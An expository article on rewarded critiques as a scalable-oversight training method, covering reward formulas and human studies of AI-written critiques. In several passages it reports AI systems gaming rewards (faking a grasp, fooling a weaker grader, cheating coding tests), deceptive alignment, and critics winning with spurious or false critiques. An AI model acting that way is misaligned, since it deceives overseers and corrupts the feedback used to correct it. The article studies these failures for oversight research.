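# Critiques as a Training Signal for AI

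## What problem are rewarded critiques meant to solve?

Rewarded critiques are a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. One AI system, the actor, produces an action, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code. A second system, the critic, writes a critique of the action. An evaluator, either a person or another AI model, then reads both and scores the action. That score sets the actor's reward, and the critic gets a higher reward when its critique convinces the evaluator that the action is bad. The actor and critic can be the same model with different instructions. The proposal belongs to a field called scalable or amplified oversight, and it responds to a weakness in how developers already train chatbots.

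### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself so that highly rewarded actions become more frequent. A chess program can get its reward from the result of the game, but no formula can score the quality of a business plan. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this problem by learning the reward from people's judgements. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method could train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

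One of the tasks in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) was a backflip, which a person recognises at a glance but can hardly write down as a rule. The simulated robot begins by moving at random, and a person watches two short clips of it and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, finds the scoring rule that best explains the person's choices, and the robot trains to score well under that rule. The system then shows the person new pairs of clips, selecting those where the reward model is least certain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and some 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

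With language models, people compare pairs of written responses instead of clips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, explains why developers ask people to rate responses as well as write good examples. Rating is quicker and cheaper, and a comparison gives information about what makes one response better than another, which a single good example does not.

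Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. In an early version, Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and revised responses using a written list of rules. RLAIF is attractive because one AI evaluator can grade many kinds of work, so engineers do not need to build a separate reward for each. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for each generation of models to grade the next, in which case the evaluator would be weaker than the model it grades.

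### What the evaluator cannot see

Both methods reward approval, the evaluator's score for an action, which in this account runs from 0 (certainly bad) to 1 (certainly good). Approval tracks quality only as far as the evaluator can tell good work from bad. In an early OpenAI experiment in 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators couldn't tell the two movements apart, so they gave both the same approval. After someone noticed the problem, the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let evaluators judge depth.

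Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. Random errors leave little to exploit, but an actor that finds a systematic error can gain reward from it every time. For example, Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour longer responses, and that tired or careless raters may also treat length as a sign of quality.

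*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, reproduces a measurement of reward hacking in Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. Over time the reward model's score rose while the game's own score fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash class model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The smaller model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. As training went on without a critic, the smaller model's approval kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined.

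Kenton and colleagues could see the decline because their problems had ground truth, a correct verdict that does not depend on the evaluator. It came from an answer key, which they kept out of this training and used only for measurement. A developer who had such a key for real work would use it as the reward. Without one, the developer sees approval rising and cannot tell that the decline has begun.

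Much of the work that people would like to hand to AI is fuzzy, meaning that no program or answer key can check the result. Open-ended research is an example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer. Human approval can still be a good reward for a fuzzy task if people judge the results reliably. For example, nobody can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people rarely get it wrong. The difficulty arises when human judgement is systematically flawed, as it often is about which research conclusions to believe. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, for which they had no supporting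 evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that on such tasks, training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so any errors that remain in the actor's work lie where reviewers are least likely to look. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how many errors will remain. People did detect the misconduct that Bowkis and colleagues cite from recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks.

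Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, expects the method to fail as models improve. In October 2026, he told reporters that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Penalties for cheating do not fully solve the problem, because they apply only to cheating that an evaluator catches. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that models sometimes respond to such penalties by cheating more cleverly.

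### Finding a flaw and checking one

Shah and colleagues illustrate the proposed remedy with a developer who is training an AI to write long, complex legal contracts. If one contract runs to several thousand pages, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it achieves what the client wanted. Scoring that one contract would already be prohibitively expensive, and training needs a great many scores. A second AI, trained to point out flaws, could show that the contract is bad by identifying only a few lines, perhaps a clause that lets a supplier cancel without notice. A person would still decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose, but could do so quickly because the AI had already found them.

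The hope is that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A well-studied counterpart in computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, in which one is given a map of towns and roads and must find a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the worst case, known methods for finding such a trip take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but one can quickly check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". Most theorists believe that NP is the larger class, though nobody has proved it.

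Leike and colleagues take this belief as support for RLHF's assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks, just as people who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. Critiques use the same advantage again when the whole result is too hard to judge. In logical notation, ordinary RLHF resembles ∃x φ(x), where the actor looks for some action x and the evaluator checks that x has the desired property φ. Adding a helper, such as a critic, extends this to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). If y stands for a critique and φ(x, y) means that x survives it, then a good action is one that survives every possible critique. The evaluator cannot read every critique and reads only those the critic selects.

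A critic can therefore show that a contract is bad by pointing to a few faulty lines, but the evaluator can't confirm that a contract is sound in the same way. The evaluator has to infer soundness from a capable critic's failure to find anything damaging, and that inference is only as reliable as the critic's search.

The value of rewarded critiques also depends on how well the evaluator can check what the critic finds. A computer can check without error that a round trip visits every town, but a person checking a critique can be wrong. A clause that looks ruinous on page 40 of a contract may be harmless because of a definition on page 2,900, and a reader shown only page 40 would reject a good contract. Leike and colleagues concede that judging is not always easier than doing, since a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to judge as the question was to answer. They expect judging to become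 easier than doing again once the actor must also explain its answer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that raters may struggle to tell whether a critique is accurate, and they hope that having AI criticize the critique will help. The analogy with NP makes the hope behind rewarded critiques precise, but it cannot establish that people or weaker AI models check critiques reliably.

Another reason to give the search to an AI is that a critic built from the same model as the actor improves along with it, while a human evaluator's abilities stay roughly the same. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues think adversarial criticism is more likely to last than alternatives such as continually retraining the reward model.

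### Two ways for supervision to fail

Better evaluation alone would not make an AI system safe. Christiano argues for AI-assisted supervision in several steps. Developers randomly sample some of the actor's decisions and evaluate them with AI help. The evaluation is good enough that any action the actor knows people would reject on reflection has a low expected reward. The reward therefore ranks actions by how good they are, and training selects a model that tries to produce good ones. The evaluation only has to account for what the actor itself knows, so an accident that neither people nor the actor could have foreseen does not undermine the argument. A critic that knows what the actor knows has, in principle, enough information to evaluate the actor's decisions this well.

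Christiano sees two main ways training can fail. In the first, the evaluator approves a contract that the actor, in effect, knows to be defective, and training reinforces whatever produced it. The second can happen even if every score is correct. Training might produce a model that earns high reward only because doing so serves its own long-term aims, and that pursues those aims once it meets conditions unlike those in training. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned. During training it would produce sound contracts, so a critic looking for flaws in them would correctly find none.

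Rewarded critiques address the first failure. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction between specification gaming, where the reward is flawed, and goal misgeneralisation, where a model pursues an undesired goal in situations unlike its training, with or without intent to deceive. They aim amplified oversight at specification gaming. They would also use such methods to monitor models after training, when a deceptively aligned model might finally do something that a critic could point to. That use requires a critic during deployment and does not change the model's aims.

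### From proposals to training experiments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a training game in which two AIs argue before a human judge and can earn reward by exposing each other's errors. The same year, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains AI helpers on simpler tasks and uses them to help people evaluate harder work. For an AI that writes a fantasy novel, the helpers might summarise the plot and check the grammar. Once language models could write usable criticism, researchers trained critics to assist human evaluators. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports on models that learned from examples to describe flaws in summaries, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train critics that catch bugs in code. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues, and separately Wells and colleagues, trained an actor and a critic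 against each other on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as evaluator. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic reduced reward hacking. Wells and colleagues also obtained more accurate actors, but their critic learned to win with spurious critiques, which allege a flaw that is absent or does not matter.

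## How is the critic rewarded, and why should that expose bad actions?

In the method's simplest form, the actor and the critic receive opposite rewards based on the same approval score. For example, the task might be to plan how a hospital should move its patient records to a new computer system. The actor produces an action a, in this case a plan, and the critic writes a critique c. The evaluator reads both and gives an approval score J(a,c) between 0 and 1. The actor's reward is J(a,c) and the critic's is 1 − J(a,c), so training favours plans that keep high approval despite the critique, and critiques that lower approval.

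Kenton and colleagues used these formulas in their mathematics experiments. The actor's reward was the share of the evaluator's eight votes in its favour, so if six votes went to the actor, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles, training as the actor on roughly half of each batch and as the critic on the other half. In either role it could reason privately first, but the evaluator saw only the finished solution and critique. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. But the reward formula stayed the same, so the critic still received a higher reward for lowering approval of a correct solution.

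Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, asks the evaluator for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". It then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of the two words, which gives a graded score from a single reading.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Subtracting ½ from each reward turns it into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This doesn't change either player's best move. The evaluator receives no reward, so it is not a player. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models a related game, treats the human judge as a fixed parameter that helps determine the players' payoffs. The same actor and critic may therefore settle on different behaviour under a different evaluator.

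### The action that survives its strongest critique

Suppose the actor can offer the hospital two plans. Plan A is good. Plan B is quicker and cheaper, but it deletes the old records before anyone has checked the copies. An evaluator working alone overlooks the deletion and gives A an approval score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.9. After reading the strongest critique of each plan, the evaluator lowers A's score to 0.7 because the move will take two extra weeks, and B's to 0.2 because of the deletion.

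| | Plan A (good) | Plan B (flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's reward without a critic, J(a) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Actor's reward after the strongest critique, J(a,c) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Critic's reward, 1 − J(a,c) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Critic's reward for the drop in approval, J(a) − J(a,c) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Without a critic, training pushes the actor towards B, which earns 0.9 against 0.8 for A. With the critic, A earns 0.7 and B 0.2, so training pushes the actor towards A.

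The same reasoning applies to any number of actions and critiques. Once the actor has chosen a, the critic earns most by writing the critique that makes J(a,c) as small as possible. Call the resulting approval V(a), so that V(a) = min_c J(a,c). Against such a critic the actor's reward for a is V(a), and its best choice is the action with the highest V. The actor's reward is then

max_a min_c J(a,c).

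Arcadia Alignment describes this action as the one that "survives the strongest critique". The two operations are in this order because the critic writes after seeing the plan and can tailor its objection to it. If the critic had to write first, it could warn about record transfers in general but could not point to B's deletion step.

The critic is meant to reveal information that the actor has no incentive to volunteer. An actor that presents B on its own earns 0.9 by not mentioning the deletion. Shah and colleagues argue that if an AI gives a worse answer than the best it knows, an opponent with the same knowledge can point this out and win. By contrast, they say, an AI asked to explain its own output might give a convincing explanation in bad faith.

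If training succeeds, the actor stops proposing B, and the critique that would have exposed it rarely appears. The critic then mostly faces A and earns 0.3. A low critic reward can therefore mean either that the actor has improved or that the critic is missing flaws. After training, the developer can leave the critic out, since the actor has already learned which plans survive critique. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make the same point about their own training game in *AI safety via debate*. Once trained, their system can stop after stating its answer, though the AIs could still simulate a debate to strengthen it.

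### Rewarding the drop in approval

An alternative is to reward the critic for how much its critique lowers the evaluator's score. The evaluator scores the action alone, giving J(a), and then scores it again with the critique, giving J(a,c). The critic's reward is the drop, J(a) − J(a,c).

For any one action, this reward favours the same critique as 1 − J(a,c). The evaluator sets J(a) without reading the critique, so the critic can increase the drop only by lowering J(a,c). Suppose the critic could also make a weak complaint about plan B's cost, which would leave approval at 0.85. Under the original formula, the complaint earns 0.15 and the critique about the deletion earns 0.8. If the reward is the drop, the two critiques earn 0.05 and 0.7, so the critique about the deletion still leads by 0.65.

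The two formulas do differ across actions. Suppose the evaluator gives a plan 0.1 before seeing a critique, and the critique lowers that to 0.05. The critic's reward is 0.95 under the original formula but 0.05 if it is the drop in approval. The drop measures the critique's effect, but the evaluator must also judge the plan without the critique. The drop can be negative if a clumsy attack makes the plan look better.

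The choice of formula also matters when one model plays both actor and critic. Under the original formula, the two rewards sum to 1 for every plan, but if the critic is rewarded with the drop in approval, they sum to J(a), the evaluator's unaided approval. J(a) is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so a training algorithm that credited the choice of plan with both rewards would favour B, just as training without a critic does. The developer can avoid this by crediting the plan only with the actor's reward and the critique only with the critic's.

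### Two conditions that make the best-scoring action good

A critic that minimises approval will attack every plan, including the good ones. For the method to work, these attacks must do more damage to bad actions than to good ones. The simplest way to guarantee this is to fix two levels of approval, α and β, with β above α, and to require that:

- for every bad action, some critique brings approval down to α or below;
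- for every good action, no critique brings approval below β.

By the condition on bad actions, V(b) ≤ α for every bad action b, and by the condition on good actions, V(g) ≥ β for every good action g. Since β is greater than α, every good action has a higher V than every bad one. The actor's best choice is the action with the highest V, so that choice is good if at least one good action is available. In the hospital example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7 satisfy both conditions.

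"Good" and "bad" refer to ground truth, and the developer must decide what counts as each. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, only the final answer mattered, so a solution that reached the right answer by a faulty argument counted as good. A critique that led the evaluator to reject that solution would have violated the condition on good actions, even if it identified a real mistake.

Under both conditions, a critique has to convince the evaluator but does not have to be true. For example, Arcadia Alignment published two critiques of a program meant to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each. The program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. Both critiques tested it on two arms with one point each, where the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step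 to reach a point, one to return to the centre and three more on average to reach the other point. One critique miscalculated the true value as 6 and found no counterexample, and the evaluator's approval was 0.59. The other miscalculated it as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and approval fell to 0. The second critique exposed a bad program with a false calculation that the evaluator accepted, and it would earn the full reward of 1 under the formula 1 − J(a,c).

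An evaluator who accepts a false calculation against a bad program might also accept one against a good program. The condition on good actions is therefore demanding. The evaluator must not reject a good action in response to any critique the critic could write, including a misleading one. The condition on bad actions requires only one effective critique for each bad action, but the critic must be able to find it and the evaluator must understand it.

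Irving and colleagues base their proposal on a similar assumption, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Leike and colleagues consider this assumption unproven. They say experiments would have to settle whether it holds for statements that are not easy to check against facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the AIs are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### A weaker condition that is enough

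The argument doesn't need fixed levels α and β. It is enough if, on each task, some good action keeps more approval after its strongest critique than any bad action keeps after its own. Then no bad action can have the highest V, because that good action's V is higher.

In this version, the critic can considerably lower approval of good actions. On a difficult task, approval might fall to 0.4 for the best good plan and to 0.3 or below for every bad plan. On an easy task, a good plan might keep 0.9 and a bad one 0.8. No single pair of levels separates good plans from bad ones on both tasks, because the bad plan on the easy task keeps more approval than the best good plan on the difficult one. But the actor's best choice on each task is still a good plan.

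The weaker condition also gives the developer less information. With fixed levels, approval of α or below after the strongest critique shows that an action is bad. If the actor can't find a good solution to a task, all its actions score α or below, and the developer can see the problem. Under the weaker condition, scores only rank actions on the same task. If all the available actions are bad, training pushes the actor towards the one that is easiest to defend, and the developer can't tell from its score that it is bad.

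Critiques can also steer the actor away from the best action when good actions are available. Suppose the hospital has a third plan, better than A, which relies on an unfamiliar technique that a critic can easily make sound dangerous. If the third plan's approval falls to 0.5, the actor learns to propose A instead. The proof guarantees that the chosen plan is good, but not that it is the best.

### Allowing for imperfect critics and actors

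Real training never searches through every critique or every action, so the critic may not find its strongest critique. Suppose that, on average, it leaves approval at most ε higher than its strongest critique would. A bad action then earns at most α + ε on average, while a good action still earns at least β, because a weaker critique can only leave it with more approval. Good actions therefore still earn more on average than bad ones as long as ε is smaller than β − α.

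In the hospital example, suppose the critic notices B's deletion step in a fraction p of its attempts and otherwise makes the weak complaint about cost. B's average reward is then 0.85 − 0.65p, which is below A's 0.7 when p is greater than 3/13, or about 23%. Training responds to average rewards over many attempts, so a critic that misses the deletion step three times out of four can still push the actor towards the good plan. If p is below 23%, training favours B.

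A similar calculation applies to an actor that has not fully learned its best choice. If its average reward on a task is within δ of the highest possible, it proposes bad actions at most a fraction δ/(β − α − ε) of the time. With a perfect critic and a gap of 0.5, an actor whose average reward is 0.05 below the maximum proposes bad actions at most 10% of the time. When the gap is narrow, the same shortfall allows many more bad actions.

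Arcadia Alignment simulates this process without training either model. For each task it generates a pool of N actions and several critiques of each, and the evaluator scores every pair. The calculation begins with the critiques. For each action, a simulated critic draws m critiques at random from the pool and keeps the one with the lowest approval, and averaging over such draws gives the action a score. A simulated actor then draws n actions and keeps the one with the highest score. Draws are with replacement, so the same item can come up twice. If r is an action's rank in the pool, with N the highest, the actor selects it with probability

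(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the probability that all of them rank below it. With only the two hospital plans in the pool, the actor selects the higher-scoring plan half the time when n is 1, 87.5% of the time when n is 3 and 99.9% of the time when n is 10. Without a critic, the bad plan, B, scores higher, so increasing n makes the actor almost certain to choose it. A critic that reliably finds the strongest critiques makes A score higher, and the actor then becomes almost certain to choose the good plan as n increases.

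The proof also doesn't account for the two sides changing together during real training. Irving and colleagues warn that, in unstable training, AIs might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty and then lose to a dishonest variant that appears by chance. Rewarded critiques face a similar risk. Once the actor stops proposing plans like B, the critic gets little practice in attacking them. If it forgets how, B again earns the actor more reward, and the actor may return to it until the critic relearns the objection.

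### Early statements of the reward

Paul Christiano's essays contain early versions of the idea. *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital and from his blog on AI control, considers a user, such as a consumer choosing financial products, who needs advice from experts who care neither about the user nor about the truth. The user can control only how the experts are rewarded. One option is to get a recommendation from one expert, ask another to argue against it, and "reward whichever one of them is more persuasive". Christiano introduces this as a classical example and leaves open whether any such arrangement would work. He says it would require the user to tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that the experts chose to be as compelling as possible, honest or not. The conditions on α and β make that requirement precise.

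Another of Christiano's essays, *Optimizing with comparisons* on Arbital, describes earlier proposals of his in which a critic reviews each action and can make a counterproposal. The evaluator adjusts the action's rating according to how good the counterproposal is. This critic exposes a bad plan by offering a better one, while the critic in the hospital example has to explain what is wrong with the plan. Christiano then simplifies the scheme by having the evaluator compare two actions directly. One AI can produce both actions, and neither has to come after the other. He notes that if this kind of training converges at all, it converges to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

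Irving and colleagues come closest to the reward described here. They mention an AI that learns both to give answers and to point out flaws in answers, and they treat it as a stage on the way to longer debates. In their two-step game, Alice makes a statement x to get a human judge to say yes to a question q, and Bob replies with a statement y to get a no. Alice can win against every reply if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

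where H is the judge's verdict, in the same form as the formula for critiques in the analogy with NP. If approval is always 0 or 1, it holds exactly when the maximum over a of the minimum over c is 1. Each player in their game maximises its probability of winning. If J(a,c) is the probability that the judge says yes, Alice's reward is J(a,c) and Bob's is 1 − J(a,c).

In the same year, Leike and colleagues described a different reward for the helpers in recursive reward modelling. The user scores the proposer's work with the helper's assistance, and also scores that assistance to train the helper. This reward does not depend on lowering approval, though they mention that the AIs could be copies of one system playing against each other. A helper that correctly reported no serious flaw in plan A could earn a high score. A critic whose reward is 1 − J(a,c) would earn only 0.2 for the same report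 if approval stayed at 0.8, and 0.3 if it instead complained about the extra two weeks and lowered approval to 0.7.

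## Do model-written critiques help people find flaws?

A critique improves the training signal only if the evaluator judges the action more accurately with it than without it. Researchers have tested this on people since 2022, first with summaries of short texts and later with code, factual claims and scientific papers. People who saw model-written critiques generally reported more flaws. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and people also accepted some criticism that was wrong.

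### Critics trained by imitation

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They trained the models to predict summaries and critiques that people had written, and did not reward critiques for convincing anyone. In one example, a model asked to describe a story's setting said it was a medieval kingdom. The king in the story is "Minecraft Steve", so the right criticism was that the summary should mention a video game.

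In the main experiment, people wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. In half of the conditions they also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could copy and edit. With this help they found about 50% more criticisms without taking much longer. Most of these criticisms came from the model, and people edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. When the summaries were also written by a model, people found something to criticise in 78% of them with help, compared with 54% without it, and the average rating they gave these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

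A lower rating is an improvement only if the criticism is right. To check whether people were accepting bad critiques, Saunders and colleagues asked some people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Evaluators who saw model-written critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who did not. The summary writers also checked the evaluators' criticisms and judged 71% to be valid when the evaluator had seen model-written critiques and 73% when the evaluator had not.

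Evaluators made more criticisms with help, though the share that were valid hardly changed. They made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary with help and 0.62 without. If the shares apply to the same criticisms, invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Even with help, evaluators missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The check covered only misleading summaries, so it can't show how often the critiques led people to doubt a sound one.

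Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of summaries from the weakest models but in over 30% of those from the strongest. Critiques improved faster than summaries became harder to criticise, so larger models were better at criticising their own work. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could check every critique. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning of both the model that writes the answers and the model that critiques them. Their best critic was still helpful less often than human critics, and it seemed to detect some flaws that it didn't mention.

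### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic with RLHF instead of imitation, and had it review code instead of summaries. The critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes passages from a program and comments on each. For example, one program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's full path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could pass the check.

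The researchers tested the critic on two kinds of bugs. Some were bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and a human rater had already noticed. Paid contractors inserted the others by editing ChatGPT's code, adding a subtle bug and describing it. In one case, the original code created several separate lists, and the edited code created several references to the same list, so changing one changed them all. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. Inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, but less typical of the mistakes that models make.

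After inserting a bug, a contractor compared three model-written critiques of the code with a fourth based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, omitted severe problems, invented a problem or complained about trivial ones. The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating that took these features into account, following instructions that favoured accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. A reward model trained on these overall ratings then supplied CriticGPT's reward.

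CriticGPT was thus rewarded for the rated quality of its critiques, not for changing anyone's verdict. Under the formula 1 − J(a,c), a critic gains by inventing a bug in sound code if the evaluator believes it, whereas CriticGPT would lose reward if the rater recognised the invention. Raters were also well placed to judge, because most of the training data contained a bug they had inserted themselves. When they had no known bug to refer to, they agreed with each other less, and critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. CriticGPT's results therefore show what people can do with good critiques, but they are weaker evidence that rewarding a critic for lowering approval would produce good critiques.

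Contractors preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% on inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used, and spent around 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They think it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models.

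A critic can catch more bugs simply by alleging more of them. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include invented problems and nitpicks. They controlled this trade-off with a search over 28 samples for each program, which picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + k × number of quoted passages.

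A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more spurious claims. The researchers do not know which value of k would be best for training an actor. CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked less than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, but much more than people did.

When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. They were more comprehensive than critiques contractors wrote alone but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mostly contributed by filtering its comments.

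In a further test, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of reading a critique. There was also no ground truth for these answers, so some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes.

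### Reviewing code and scientific papers

Critiques can also draw people's attention away from flaws that the critic missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recorded 29 developers doing 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. The developers worked alone, started from a GPT-4 review, or started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as AI-written. Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, since developers still had to check each comment against the code.

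*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, a 2025 study at the company WirelessCar Sweden, compared AI reviews shown at the start with an assistant that developers could question when they wished. Developers generally preferred the reviews shown at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not establish which form helps them find more flaws.

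Newer AI critics can find important problems in expert work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged in turn whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had raised.

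GPT-5.2's advantage came from the significance of its criticisms and the evidence behind them. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated humans, often because they did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers or exaggerated minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similar complaints about the AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Authors and reviewers who answered its survey praised the reviews' thoroughness but objected to nitpicking, verbosity and factual errors.

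Asking several models for critiques may add less than hoped. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The study also gave experts 469 hours in total, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. It shows that the critiques contain useful information, but it did not test whether a hurried evaluator would separate the correct criticisms from the rest.

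### When evaluators rely too much on the assistant

Over-reliance means deferring to an AI assistant when it is wrong, so that its help makes the evaluator's judgement worse. It can happen because people assume a machine is right, or because they favour information that supports what they already believe.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted all of the model's original answers. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group did better than the others when the model's answer was wrong,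 but had no significant advantage overall.

The result was less encouraging than that of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so a useful team of people and models needs a way to identify cases where people still judge better.

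*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on human raters instead. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often repeated attempts agreed. The AI's verdicts matched trained fact-checkers' labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

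The researchers then gave raters different kinds of AI help with the low-confidence sentences. The table shows individual raters' accuracy when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
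| Arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Of the forms of help tested, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Only showing evidence alone significantly raised average accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided over-reliance on the AI but did not help when the AI was right, perhaps because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

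A critique argues for a verdict, so it resembles the more leading kinds of help. One could limit a critic to quoting evidence and let the evaluator draw the conclusion. But the assistant in this experiment learned by imitating human fact-checkers. A critic rewarded for lowering approval could choose misleading quotations, so the experiment can't show that such a critic's evidence would be equally safe.

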